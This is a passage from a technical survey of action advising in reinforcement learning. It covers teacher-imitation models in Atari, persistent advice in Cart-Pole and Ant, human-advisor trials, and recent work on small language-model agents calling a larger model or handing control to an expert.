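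### Training a model of the teacher

A table of advised states is useful only if the student returns to exactly the same states, which a student that learns from a game's screen almost never does. In *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana replaced the table with a neural network that learns to predict what the teacher would advise. The method has three stages:

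1. **Collection.** The student asks for advice at every step until it has used its 10,000 suggestions, and stores each screen with the advised action.
2. **Imitation.** It trains the new network, which is separate from the one that estimates its Q-values, to predict the advised action from the screen.
3. **Reuse.** At the start of each later episode, the student decides at random, with a probability of one half, whether to use this model. If it does, it replaces its random exploratory moves with the model's predictions wherever the model is confident enough.

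The student measures the model's confidence with dropout, one of the methods in Nuttall's comparison. It runs the same screen through the model 100 times and computes the variance of the outputs. Suppose there are two possible moves and, in four of these runs, the model gives "up" probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.90. The variance is 0.0002, which suggests that the model has trained on similar screens. On an unfamiliar screen, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.1. The threshold is 0.01, so the student uses the model's prediction on the first screen and makes its usual random move on the second.

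The student uses the model only for exploratory moves because it needs to act on its own Q-values to find out which are wrong. It does not use the model in half the episodes, to keep its stored experiences varied.

The researchers tested the method in three Atari games: Enduro, a car race; Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road; and Pong. Training lasted 3 million steps, so the teacher advised on about 0.3 percent of them. The researchers also recorded what the teacher would have done at every step, without showing this to the student. The last column gives the share of imitated moves that matched the teacher's choice.

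| Game | Score, no advice | Score, early advising | Score, early advising and imitation | Imitated moves | Matched the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,022 | 1,096 | 1,113 | 67,198 | 54% |
| Freeway | 26.9 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 104,770 | 85% |
| Pong | −2.8 | 6.7 | 13.4 | 72,581 | 68% |

Each suggestion gave the student between 7 and 10 further moves. The benefit was largest in Pong, where imitation doubled the final score of early advising. In Enduro it barely changed the final score but increased the area under the learning curve by 27 percent, and in Freeway it added little to either. These results are averages of only three runs.

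In Enduro, the student learned faster even though about 31,000 of the imitated moves, almost half, were not what the teacher would have advised. That is three times the entire advice budget. The likely reason is that the imitated moves replaced random ones, which would probably have matched the teacher's even less often. An imitation model can therefore be useful for exploration even if it is much too inaccurate to play the game by itself.

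### Choosing which advice to collect

Early advising trains the model on whatever states the student meets first, including many nearly identical screens. In their second paper on imitation, İlhan and colleagues made three changes, including the automatic threshold described in the previous section, which is based on the model's uncertainty in the advised states it predicts correctly. They also let the student use the model for any move, not only exploratory ones. The student did this in half of the episodes at first, and this share fell to 10 percent between steps 500,000 and 2 million.

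The third change was to use the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask. The student asks the teacher only when the uncertainty is above the threshold, which saves its budget when it already has similar advice. The model trains again after every 2,500 new suggestions, or sooner if they come in slowly, so the student gradually stops asking about situations the model has learned.

The budget was 25,000 suggestions over 5 million steps. İlhan and colleagues added the changes one at a time, which shows how much each contributed to the final scores:

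| Student | Enduro | Freeway | Pong | Q\*bert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,066 | 32.0 | 1.0 | 3,155 | 4,496 |
| Early advising | 1,131 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 2,278 | 6,538 |
| Original imitation method | 1,128 | 32.1 | 9.4 | 2,435 | 8,054 |
| + automatic threshold | 1,118 | 32.3 | 10.5 | 2,359 | 7,851 |
| + longer reuse | 1,102 | 32.1 | 11.2 | 3,764 | 8,083 |
| + asking when the model is unsure | 1,184 | 32.1 | 11.8 | 3,814 | 8,614 |
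| *Teacher's score* | *1,556* | *28.8* | *12.0* | *3,705* | *8,178* |

The automatic threshold did about as well as the hand-tuned one. Longer reuse made the largest difference, mainly in Q\*bert, and led to about ten times as many imitated moves. Choosing which advice to collect seems to have helped in Seaquest, where the student asked about a wider variety of situations. But the gain of about 530 points is smaller than the spread between runs, and there were again only three runs.

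Sahir and colleagues, including İlhan, later ran the complete method ten times in each of the same games. It learned significantly faster than early advising in Pong and Freeway. In Q\*bert, it averaged 610 points in the middle third of training, compared with 1,709 for a student without advice. However, it finished ahead of that student, with 3,508 points to 2,679. Storing advice probably did not cause the low score in the middle third, because early advising without reuse scored even lower in that period. In another version, the student asked for advice based on its own uncertainty instead of the model's. This spread the requests over more of the training, but the results did not differ significantly.

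### Spreading advice to similar states

A second line of work, mostly by Francisco Cruz and his co-authors, calls stored advice persistent. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped states into clusters and stored advice for each cluster. When the student would otherwise have explored at random, it repeated the cluster's advice with a probability that started at 80 percent and fell over time.

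They simulated three advisors, varying how often the advisor answered and how often it was right. The best always answered and was always right. The realistic one, based on an earlier trial with people, answered 47 percent of the time and was right 95 percent of the time. The poor one answered 24 percent of the time and was right 47 percent of the time, about half the realistic advisor's rates. The task was Cart-Pole, in which the student can only push the cart left or right.

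With the realistic advisor, students that stored advice reached their final level about 100 episodes earlier than those that used each piece of advice only once. With the best advisor, storage made no difference because the student never had to act without advice. Students of the poor advisor often failed to learn the task at all, whether or not they stored advice, and did worse than a student without an advisor. The task had only two possible actions, so choosing at random would have been right slightly more often than this advisor was. Nguyen and colleagues lowered the frequency and accuracy of advice together, so their experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from each, but rare advice alone is unlikely to make a student worse.

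The clusters were also very broad. The method for choosing the number of clusters gave three in Cart-Pole, so each stored action covered roughly a third of the states the student could encounter.

*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* replaces the clusters with a network called an encoder, which turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers. The encoder trains in advance on the teacher's own play, learning to predict the teacher's actions, so situations in which the teacher acts alike get similar lists. The student then stores each piece of advice with its list. At a step without advice:

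1. The student encodes its recent states and finds stored lists whose similarity to the new one exceeds a threshold, which was 0.95 in Cart-Pole.
2. It takes the five most similar and combines their actions, by majority vote if the actions are separate choices and by averaging if they are quantities such as forces.
3. It rejects the result if the five actions disagree too much. Otherwise it may carry out the action, with a probability that starts at 80 percent and falls slowly.

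In Cart-Pole, step 3 can never reject anything, because it requires at least half of the stored actions to agree, and with only two possible actions, at least half always do.

The simulated advisor answered half the time in every experiment and, in the main ones, always gave the teacher's action. Each result is the average of nine runs. In Cart-Pole, the students with encoders learned fastest early on. Inverted Pendulum is a similar task in which the student also chooses how hard to push. The students with encoders again started well there, but their rewards later fell as averaging produced unsuitable actions. In Ant, where the student controls the joints of a four-legged robot, the early gain over the older methods was larger. The early gain was also substantial in a version of Ant that hid part of the robot's velocity from the student.

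The table shows the average number of times students repeated stored advice, for one of the two encoders tested.

| Advice stored for | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A cluster | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Similar encoded states | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |

Storing advice for exact states is pointless in these tasks. However, repeating advice more often is not always better. In Ant, the students with clusters repeated advice more often than those with this encoder but gained less from it. They had only two clusters, so they had only two stored sets of joint movements to cover every position of a walking robot.

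The comparison between encoders and clusters also gives the encoders an advantage, because they learn from recordings of the teacher's play, which contain far more of the teacher's decisions than the advice does. The paper acknowledges that part of the improvement may come from this extra information. With a human teacher, someone would have to record that play first.

### Mistakes that use no budget

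An advice budget counts each suggestion once, however often the student repeats it. If a teacher makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong, a student that follows each once takes 50 bad steps. If the student then repeats every suggestion forty times, it takes another 2,000 bad steps, but the budget still counts only 1,000 suggestions. In Seaquest, the student in İlhan and colleagues' final version made about 240,000 moves by imitation, and about 60,000 of them differed from what the teacher would have advised. The researchers could count these differences because they recorded the teacher's choices throughout, but a student in practical use would have no such record.

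Storing advice can also prevent the teacher from correcting it. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) tested students in Mountain Car whose simulated advisor never advised twice in the same state. These students needed the advisor in fewer than 1 percent of their steps, but the advisor could not correct any mistake it made. In a driving task, two general rules did as well as 232 separate suggestions. A general rule can cover many states, such as the advice in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* to go up whenever the student is on a ladder, so a single bad rule affects every state it covers.

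The usual protection against bad stored advice is decay, in which the student follows the advice with a probability that falls over time. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared two Mountain Car students that stored advice from a realistic, occasionally mistaken advisor and could not tell good advice from bad. The student that used decay did better than both the one that always obeyed stored advice and a student without an advisor. But decay discards good advice as quickly as bad, and the best decay rate depends on the task, as Zhu and colleagues' results with ρ at 0.99 show.

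Deleting advice that turns out badly is more selective, but in a noisy task it removes good advice after one unlucky result. It can also keep bad advice. If the student's Q-value for an advised action is 0.1 and the action's true value is 0.3, the Q-value will tend to rise at first each time the student repeats the action, so the student may keep the advice even if another action is worth 0.6.

Confidence limits stop the student from applying advice in situations unlike those in which it was given. Loosening the limit in Ant, by lowering the similarity threshold, led students to repeat more advice and learn faster at first, but they later failed to settle on a good policy. The limits do not detect advice that was wrong from the start, and a model trained on many examples of the same mistake will repeat it with high confidence. With an advisor that was right only 90 percent of the time, the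 encoder method was as sensitive to errors as the older methods.

Combining several stored suggestions can correct occasional errors but not errors that the suggestions share, as with a vote among teachers. Averaging the suggestions, which Ant requires, also lets every wrong one shift the result.

A student could also use part of its advice budget to check what it has stored, though none of these studies tested this. In Seaquest, the student could have asked the teacher about 100 randomly chosen imitated moves. This would have used 0.4 percent of the budget and estimated the model's 25 percent error rate to within about 9 percentage points. The student could then have relied on its model less, or asked for more advice where the model was wrong.

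## Experiments with human advisors

Almost every teacher described so far was a program. In Pac-Man, soccer and the Atari games, the teacher was usually a trained agent. In the work on persistent advice, including the encoder experiments of 2026, it was a simulated user, a program that gives advice at a set frequency and makes mistakes at a set rate.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) discusses the mental effort of human teachers, but all the advice in its experiments came from a program that knew the maze perfectly. The program gave advice either 5 percent or 1 percent of the time, and in its less accurate setting half of that advice was random. Even the inaccurate advice was better than none. With the more frequent advice, students used about 75 suggestions per episode for at least 250 episodes, or more than 18,000 in all.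 A person giving one suggestion every five seconds would need about 26 hours to give that many.

### The trials with people

The human trials were much smaller. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared people who gave action advice with people who judged the student's last action. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) made a similar comparison with spoken instructions. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) describes a follow-up trial in which students responded to advice in different ways. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) repeated that trial in Minecraft.

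| Trial | People | Task | How people gave advice | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bignold and colleagues | 20 (10 gave action advice) | Mountain Car | two keys | advice and judgements |
| Krening | 24 | a rescue on a small grid | spoken directions | advice and judgements |
| Feigh and Krening | 24 | a similar game | spoken directions | four ways of responding to advice |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 24, then 30 | a Minecraft maze | arrow keys | four ways of responding to advice |

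None of these trials set an advice budget. People stopped advising when the student did what they wanted or when they no longer wanted to continue, and the researchers counted the advice. Only Bignold and colleagues measured how often the advice was correct. None of the four human trials included a student without an advisor, so they cannot show how much people's advice helped.

### Accuracy and reaction time

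Bignold and colleagues recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning. Each heard a five-minute explanation of Mountain Car, including the solution, which is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. They then watched the car for one episode and had half a second at each step to press a key. Ten could recommend left or right, and the other ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action. Both groups could also do nothing.

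*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that people recommending actions did so in 47.3 percent of steps and were right 94.9 percent of the time. People judging actions responded in 26.9 percent of steps and were right 48.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected from pressing the two keys at random.

Bignold and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is reaction time. A key pressed too late counts for the next step. Late action advice does little harm in Mountain Car, because the best action is usually the same for many steps in a row. But an untrained car's actions change almost at random, so a late judgement often applies to an action the person wasn't judging.

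An advisor who always knew the right key but pressed it one step late would be wrong once each time the right key changed. The advice would be 95 percent accurate if the key changed every 20 steps, but only 75 percent accurate if it changed every four. In the trial, too, most of the wrong advice came where the best action changes.

The 95 percent accuracy therefore depends as much on the task, Mountain Car, as on the people giving advice. Nguyen and colleagues gave their "realistic" simulated advisor almost the same accuracy and frequency in Cart-Pole, where the cart may need a push in the opposite direction every few steps. Human advisors would probably make more mistakes there. They would also do worse in a task nobody had explained to them.

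Other results from this trial are less certain. Bignold and colleagues treated differences as significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their own comparisons. The difference in accuracy would be significant by any usual standard, but the difference in how often people responded has a p-value of 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. The amount of advice is also puzzling. People responded in only 9.15 steps on average across both groups. At the rates above, that implies they watched for about 25 steps, or 12 seconds, whereas a well-trained car takes about 150 steps to leave the valley.

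### One instruction for several moves

Krening designed a student that follows each instruction for S steps, or until it receives a new one, so that a person who wants it to walk five squares down need not say "down" five times. The student also stores the advised action for every state it passes through and repeats that action when it returns to the state. If the person changes their mind, the new instruction replaces the old one.

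To choose S, the designer decides how many seconds should pass between instructions, Δt, and multiplies this by the number of steps the game takes per second, U:

S = Δt × U

Krening suggests starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds. In a game that takes 2 steps per second, an advisor who speaks every 4 seconds needs an S of 8.

The task was to find an injured person and bring them to the exit without entering a patch of radiation. In a simulation with S at 5, the instructions "down" and "right" were enough for the student to take the shortest possible route, ten steps, in every episode. Two more instructions led it along a slightly longer path away from the radiation. An advice budget could count the first case as two instructions or as ten advised moves, and the choice of unit would greatly affect how much advice the advisor could give.

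In Krening's trial, 24 people each trained one student with directions and another with spoken praise or criticism. The students given directions took less time to train, finished in fewer steps and earned more reward, although people gave both students about the same amount of input. People also found the students given directions less frustrating and more intelligent.

### Fatigue and disobedient students

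In Feigh and Krening's follow-up trial, each person trained four student agents. Training each one often took about four minutes and 2 to 10 episodes. One student followed each instruction for a single step, another followed it for five steps, a third obeyed only some of the time, and a fourth waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step student the least frustrating and the one that waited the most frustrating.

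Srivastava and colleagues used four similar students in a maze that people could see only in part. In the first experiment, people gave less advice to the students they trained in the second half of the session. Srivastava and colleagues attributed this to fatigue or loss of interest, although people may also have learned the maze and needed to give fewer instructions. The second experiment added water that ended the task if the student entered it, and the order of the students made no significant difference.

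The exception in the first experiment was the student that obeyed only 60 percent of the time. People kept advising it even late in the session, but they also found it by far the most frustrating. Frequent advice can therefore mean that the student is ignoring its advisor. When Srivastava and colleagues asked people what had affected their frustration, 67 percent in the first experiment and 50 percent in the second mentioned whether the student obeyed. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise explains that action advice is less frustrating because it immediately affects what the student does.

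Methods that make the student follow advice only with a certain probability cause a problem when the teacher is human. An artificial teacher doesn't get frustrated when its advice is ignored, but a person may give up, or may repeat the same instruction until the student obeys, which would use up an advice budget quickly.

People's opinion of the delayed student also depended on the task. In the maze with water, it was the least frustrating of the four. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that when people can't see everything, a pause gives them time to decide what to do next. However, the trials also differed in how long the delayed student followed each instruction, which was one step in Srivastava and colleagues' trial and five in Feigh and Krening's.

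The one-step student earned the most reward in both of Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, but only the disobedient student differed significantly from the others. The researchers recorded rewards while people were still giving advice, so a high score may reflect good advice in the moment more than what the student learned.

### One comparison with students that had no advisor

In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) compared students with and without human help. Their system, Time Warp, lets a person choose the student's actions at critical moments during training. They report that students with help developed a better policy in less time than those without, and that human teachers did about as well as computer teachers. This took only ten minutes of human training time.

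That is the most direct evidence in these trials that people can advise a student effectively without spending hours on it. Burn and colleagues also argue that people without special training are better suited to giving action advice than to giving rewards. Bignold and colleagues' accuracy figures support this claim, at least in Mountain Car.

None of the trials compared early advising, importance advising and mistake correcting with human teachers who could give only a fixed amount of advice. The evidence for choosing between these rules still comes from artificial teachers.

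### Time, interruptions and changes of mind

Giving the same number of suggestions can take one person much more time and effort than another. Suppose a person already watching the student needs one second per suggestion. A hundred suggestions then take under two minutes. If the student instead calls the person away from other work each time, and the person needs ten seconds to see what is happening before advising, the hundred suggestions take about 18 minutes. The interruptions may also slow down the other work.

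These human trials don't measure that burden, because everyone watched continuously for a short session. Amir and colleagues' count of examined states also leaves it out.

Frequent questions can also wear people out. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier research by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people taught a machine by answering a stream of questions. They became bored and frustrated, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching. A student that decides when to ask may save its advisor a lot of watching but still be unpleasant to teach, particularly if it keeps asking about similar states.

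People's advice also changes as they watch the student. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a human teacher tends to intervene less when a student does well and to give more explicit and frequent instructions when it struggles. People may also understand the task better after seeing the student try it. In Bignold and colleagues' trial, both groups rated their own understanding higher after the session than before.

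An advisor who has learned something may want to withdraw earlier advice. In Krening's method, this takes one new instruction. With a fixed budget, the correction would use a second suggestion, and an advisor who had used the whole budget early could not make any corrections.

### Why the advising rules don't transfer directly

Importance advising depends on the teacher's Q-values, which a person doesn't have. A person could instead rate each state's importance from 1 to 10, but there is no reason to expect one person's 7 to match another's, or their own an hour later. Experimenters would also have to find, for each person, a suitable rating above which to give advice.

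People may still be able to recognize important moments without numbers. Krening argues that people who give little advice tend to keep to the most useful instructions, such as the two that took the student through the rescue. Bignold and colleagues' advisors instead responded most often in states the car reaches only once it is driving well, where it was easier to see what to recommend. But they had no budget, so they had no reason to save advice for moments when the car needed it more.

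Another obstacle is the time a person must spend watching the student. At half a second per state, a person would need about ten hours to examine the 72,382 states that Amir and colleagues' teacher examined under mistake correcting. With early advising, a person who responded at every step would give 1,000 suggestions in just over eight minutes. At 47 percent of steps, the response rate in Bignold and colleagues' trial, this would take about 18 minutes. A person could do either in a single sitting, but in Pac-Man early advising did little for the stronger student.

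Mistake correcting also requires the person to read each announced action, judge it and reply before the student moves, and a fast game may not leave time for this. When a student moves several steps at a time, the person can also see it going the wrong way and interrupt. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that people did this with the five-step student, which would explain why it received more advice than expected in the maze without water. Interrupting corrects a mistake only after it has begun, which is good enough there but too late if the first wrong step is into water.

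### What simulated users leave out

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists seven ways human advice can vary: its accuracy, how often it is available, how long it takes to arrive, how much the advisor knows, what the advisor already believes about the student, whether they prefer praise or criticism, and whether their aims change over time. The paper's experiment models accuracy and availability, as do most of the simulated users in research on persistent advice.

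Even for accuracy and availability, the usual method reproduces only the averages. The simulated users in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* have the same chance of responding at every step and the same chance of being wrong whenever they respond. The human trials found more of a pattern:

| | People | Typical simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | mostly where the best action changes | equally likely everywhere |
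| Timing of advice | more often in some states than others | equally likely at every step |
| Late advice | common enough to affect accuracy | none |
| Amount of advice | fell during the session in one of two experiments | constant |

An advisor's mistakes do more damage in a few states when they cluster there than when the same number are spread evenly. An advisor who is right 95 percent of the time overall may be wrong most of the time at the one turning point where the student needs help.

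A simulated user can also make a method look worse than it would with people. Krening tested students with a program that gave advice at random in 20 percent of steps. When the student followed each instruction for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but worse later, because it kept walking into walls and the program took many episodes to correct it. A person would have noticed the problem and told the student to turn. Krening warns that a researcher relying on the simulation alone might have rejected the five-step version, which people in the follow-up trial found the least frustrating.

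Simulated users remain useful for experiments that would exhaust human volunteers. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports one hundred runs for each of thirteen combinations of student and advisor, and people could not repeat a task that many times without learning it themselves. Researchers can also change a simulated user's accuracy while keeping everything else the same. But a simulated user needs a known solution to give advice, so researchers cannot use one to test how well people would advise a student on a task that no program has solved.

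### Programs that advise people

In a 2014 workshop paper, *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues reversed the roles and had a program advise human Pac-Man players. They adapted the earlier advising rules for human students and reported that the new versions improved people's learning. Some of the new rules also worked better than some of the original ones when one program taught another.

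Having a program advise a human student avoids some of the problems of a human advisor, since the program can compute Q-values and monitor every state without getting tired. Reaction time still matters, though, because the student has to read each suggestion and act on it during the game. The program would need to recommend a move early enough for the student to make it.

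## Recent agents that call a stronger model or an expert for help

A company can run a small language model cheaply on its own computers and pay a provider each time it uses a larger one. When the small model calls the larger one for help, the small model acts as the student and the larger one as the teacher, so a limit on calls also limits how much the company spends.

### A web agent that gets help after it fails

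*When and What to Teach*, from September 2026, studies an agent that works in a web browser. The student is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher is GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The student receives a stream of tasks in a fixed order and has one attempt at each. In each turn of an attempt, the student reads the page and takes one action, such as clicking a button or filling in a box.

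If the student succeeds, it moves on to the next task. If it fails, the system decides whether to have the teacher attempt the same task from the beginning. A successful attempt by the teacher doesn't change the student's result on that task, and the system uses it only to train the student for later tasks.

Calling the teacher after every failure wastes many calls, because the tasks that defeat the student often defeat the teacher too. In one run with unrestricted calls, the teacher failed in 41 of 87. The system therefore keeps a record of the teacher's past attempts and estimates whether the teacher is likely to succeed this time:

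1. It turns the new task's name and goal into a list of numbers and finds the ten most similar tasks on which it has called the teacher.
2. It gives each of these a weight w_i = exp(−d_i/κ), where d_i is the distance from the new task and κ is 0.16. Similar tasks therefore count for much more than dissimilar ones.
3. It computes the weighted share of successes, where y_i is 1 if the teacher succeeded on task i and 0 if it failed:

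   p̂ = Σ y_i w_i / Σ w_i

4. It calls the teacher if p̂ is at least λ. It also calls if the weights add up to less than 0.5, because the record then contains too little relevant evidence.

Suppose three earlier tasks are close enough to count, at distances of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, and the teacher succeeded only on the middle one. Their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14, so p̂ is 0.37/1.11, or 0.33. In the experiments, λ was 0.35 for one set of tasks and 0.30 for the other. The system would skip the call in the first set, because p̂ is below λ, and make it in the second.

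A weakness of the rule is that the system adds to its record only when it calls the teacher, so it gets no new evidence from skipped calls. If the teacher fails once on a nearly identical task, even through bad luck, the system may stop calling it for tasks of that kind.

### From two attempts to one update

When the teacher succeeds, the system pairs the teacher's attempt with the student's failed one and keeps only a few turns from each. It keeps the teacher's turns that the student gives the lowest probability, since these are the least familiar to the student, and the student's own turns that the student gives the highest probability, since it is most likely to repeat them. The limit is three turns per attempt in the set of shorter tasks and four in the other.

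The system then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's turns more probable and the student's own turns less so. It does this by direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the student with a copy of itself from before the update, or by SimPO, which needs no copy. SimPO minimizes

L = −log σ( β [ log π(teacher's turns) − log π(student's turns) ] − γ )

Each log π is the student's average log-probability per turn, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is 2 and γ is 0.5. If the averages are −1.0 for the teacher's turns and −0.5 for the student's, L is 1.70. If training changes them to −0.6 and −0.9, L falls to 0.64.

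Choosing turns by their unfamiliarity can favor actions that aren't worth learning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The task is to enter an item that starts with "Gua" and ends with "uam". The teacher types "Gua", picks "Guam" from the menu, changes it to "Guaguam" and submits that. The change was unnecessary, because "Guam" already fit the wording of the task. Yet the change ranks highest among the turns to keep, because the student found it the least likely.

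### What the student gained from the calls

The two sets of tasks were MiniWoB, with 125 short exercises such as filling in forms and handling email, and TimeWarp, with 150 longer and more varied ones. The formal problem includes a limit on teacher calls, but the experiments had no such limit, and the results include the number of calls each method made. "Selective" in the table means the system used the rule above, and "trimmed" means it kept only the selected turns.

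| Method | MiniWoB: solved | Calls | TimeWarp: solved | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 30 | – | 14 | – |
| Training on the teacher's successes only | 29 | 95 | 17 | 128 |
| DPO, call after every failure | 37.5 | 87 | 41 | 105 |
| DPO, selective | 38 | 70.5 | 39.5 | 82 |
| DPO, selective and trimmed | 40.5 | 65 | 39 | 76.5 |
| SimPO, call after every failure | 44.5 | 76.5 | 50 | 97.5 |
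| SimPO, selective | 42 | 55.5 | 46 | 73 |
| SimPO, selective and trimmed | 40.5 | 63.5 | 46 | 77 |
| *Teacher alone* | *84* | – | *73* | – |

Selective calling and trimming together reduced calls by 23 percent on average and training computation by 52 percent. This made little difference to the number of tasks solved with DPO, but with SimPO the student solved four fewer tasks in each set. That difference is close to the variation between runs, and the averages appear to come from only two runs per method.

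The student's training method mattered more than the choice of which failures triggered a call to the teacher. When every failure triggered a call, switching from DPO to SimPO increased the number of solved tasks by seven in MiniWoB and nine in TimeWarp. Training only on the teacher's successes used the most calls and barely helped.

To test the calling rule separately, the paper replayed 111 recorded failures from TimeWarp, of which the teacher could solve 40. With 85 calls, the rule found 35 of those 40, compared with 31 for random calls. It found the first 20 in 45 calls, while random calling needed about 57. The rule therefore finds usable help sooner, but the advantage is modest. The replay counts the teacher's successes, not what the student learned, and the main experiment did not include a student whose teacher was called equally often but at random.

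A further test on MiniWoB, with DPO and selective calling, trimmed one attempt at a time:

| Trimmed | Tasks solved | Computation (petaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attempt | 38 | 14.4 |
| Teacher's only | 37 | 13.3 |
| Student's only | 40 | 9.1 |
| Both | 40 | 8.5 |

Most of the saving came from the student's attempts. The teacher's successful attempts on MiniWoB averaged only about three turns, so a limit of three turns removed little from them. Failed attempts can be much longer. In the "Guam" example, the student's attempt took ten turns and the teacher's took four.

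### What has changed since single-action advice

A Pac-Man teacher suggested one move in the student's current state. The web agent's teacher carries out a whole task, so one call can cover many actions, and the number of calls is a poorer measure of the teacher's total work. The web agent's teacher also acts in the states its own actions lead to, and these may be very different from the states the student reached.

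In Pac-Man, advice could prevent a mistake. The web agent gets help only after its attempt has failed, so there is no need to predict mistakes or have the student announce its actions. However, the help comes too late to prevent any harm from the failed attempt. That doesn't matter in a benchmark, where the teacher can restart the task, but on a live website the student may already have sent the wrong email.

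The web agent's rule also withholds help for a different reason: it estimates whether the teacher can help, whereas importance advising and Ask Uncertain are meant to identify where the student needs help. Torrey and Taylor's teachers played their games well enough that such an estimate was hardly needed, but GPT-4o failed on about half of the TimeWarp tasks.

### Handing over to an expert

In other recent work, the agent asks for help before acting, but the help doesn't change its policy. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a trained agent, the novice, in unfamiliar conditions. At every step, a separate rule decides whether the novice or an expert chooses the action, so control can return to the novice at any time.

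The designer has to prepare this rule without access to the expert or the new conditions. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the work, calls this problem YRC-0, where YRC stands for yielding and requesting control. It is like deploying a robot in an unfamiliar building with an operator who has never worked with it.

The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a robot arm. The test conditions may include a maze of a different size, a harder level or blocks in new colours. All the experts are programs. In the mazes and games, they are agents trained on the test conditions, and for the robot arm they are hand-written solutions.

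Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty of αR̄, where R̄ is the average reward the expert earns per step and α is a weight between 0 and 1. There is no fixed budget for these steps. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and α is 0.5. The penalty is then 0.1 points per expert step, and leaving everything to the expert yields 10 − 5 = 5 points. An agent that uses the expert for 10 steps and scores 9 ends with 9 − 1 = 8 points. Danesh and colleagues calculated each rule's result at several values of α and took the area under the resulting curve.

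### The rules for handing over

Danesh and colleagues compared these ways of deciding who acts:

- **Fixed rules.** The expert always acts, the novice always acts, or a fair coin decides at each step.
- **Tuned random choice.** The expert acts with a probability p, chosen in advance.
- **Confidence.** The expert acts when the novice's confidence is below a threshold. Five versions measure confidence in different ways, such as by the probability of the novice's preferred action or its lead over the next one.
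- **Novelty.** The expert acts when a detector called Deep SVDD classifies the situation as unlike those in training.

Every rule except the fixed ones has a setting to choose, and values can't be tested in the new conditions. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the problem on the training tasks. The real novice, which had mastered those tasks, acted as the expert, and a copy with less training acted as the novice. The researchers chose the setting that worked best in this simulation.

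For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to train a rule with the real expert in the test conditions. Nobody could prepare such a rule in advance, but it gives an idea of what is achievable.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, so none of the signals was reliably better than the rest. With 23 methods compared, even equally good ones would each come first less than once on average, so the win counts are weak evidence of which is best. Tuned random choice was among the strongest methods and beat more elaborate ones in several environments. Confidence did significantly better than novelty in 10 environments, but the novelty detector ran with its default settings.

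The rehearsal worked well. Methods that used it ranked first in 14 environments, and most results hardly improved when Danesh and colleagues replaced it with a test under the real conditions. However, they report that it did poorly in many of the environments they had excluded because they couldn't produce a suitably weak copy of the novice.

Rules trained with the real expert brought a larger improvement, doing substantially better than threshold-based rules in 10 environments. They usually did best when their input included observations of the environment, not only the novice's internal signals. This suggests that an agent trained to act alone contains little readily usable information about when it needs help.

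### Help for later and help for now

An agent can ask for help to learn or to get the current step right. In the web-agent study, help comes after the result is final, so the agent can only learn from it. The novice in YRC-Bench doesn't learn, so help affects only the current step. Action advice in Pac-Man served both purposes, since the student carried out the advised move and then learned from it.

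The best states in which to ask for help can differ between the two purposes. Suppose an office agent has five steps ahead of it and can ask an expert who is always right for help with two of them. The gain now from asking at a step is the chance that the agent would make a mistake there multiplied by the loss from that mistake. The gain later is the gain now multiplied by the number of similar steps still to come and by the share of mistakes at those steps that the help would prevent.

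| Step | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Gain now | Similar steps to come | Share prevented | Gain later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete an old customer account | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B: pick a date in a new calendar | 50% | 4 | 2 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| C: approve a large payment | 10% | 150 | 15 | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| D: set a search filter | 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 30 | 50% | 27 |
| E: read a smudged address | 40% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 0% | 0 |

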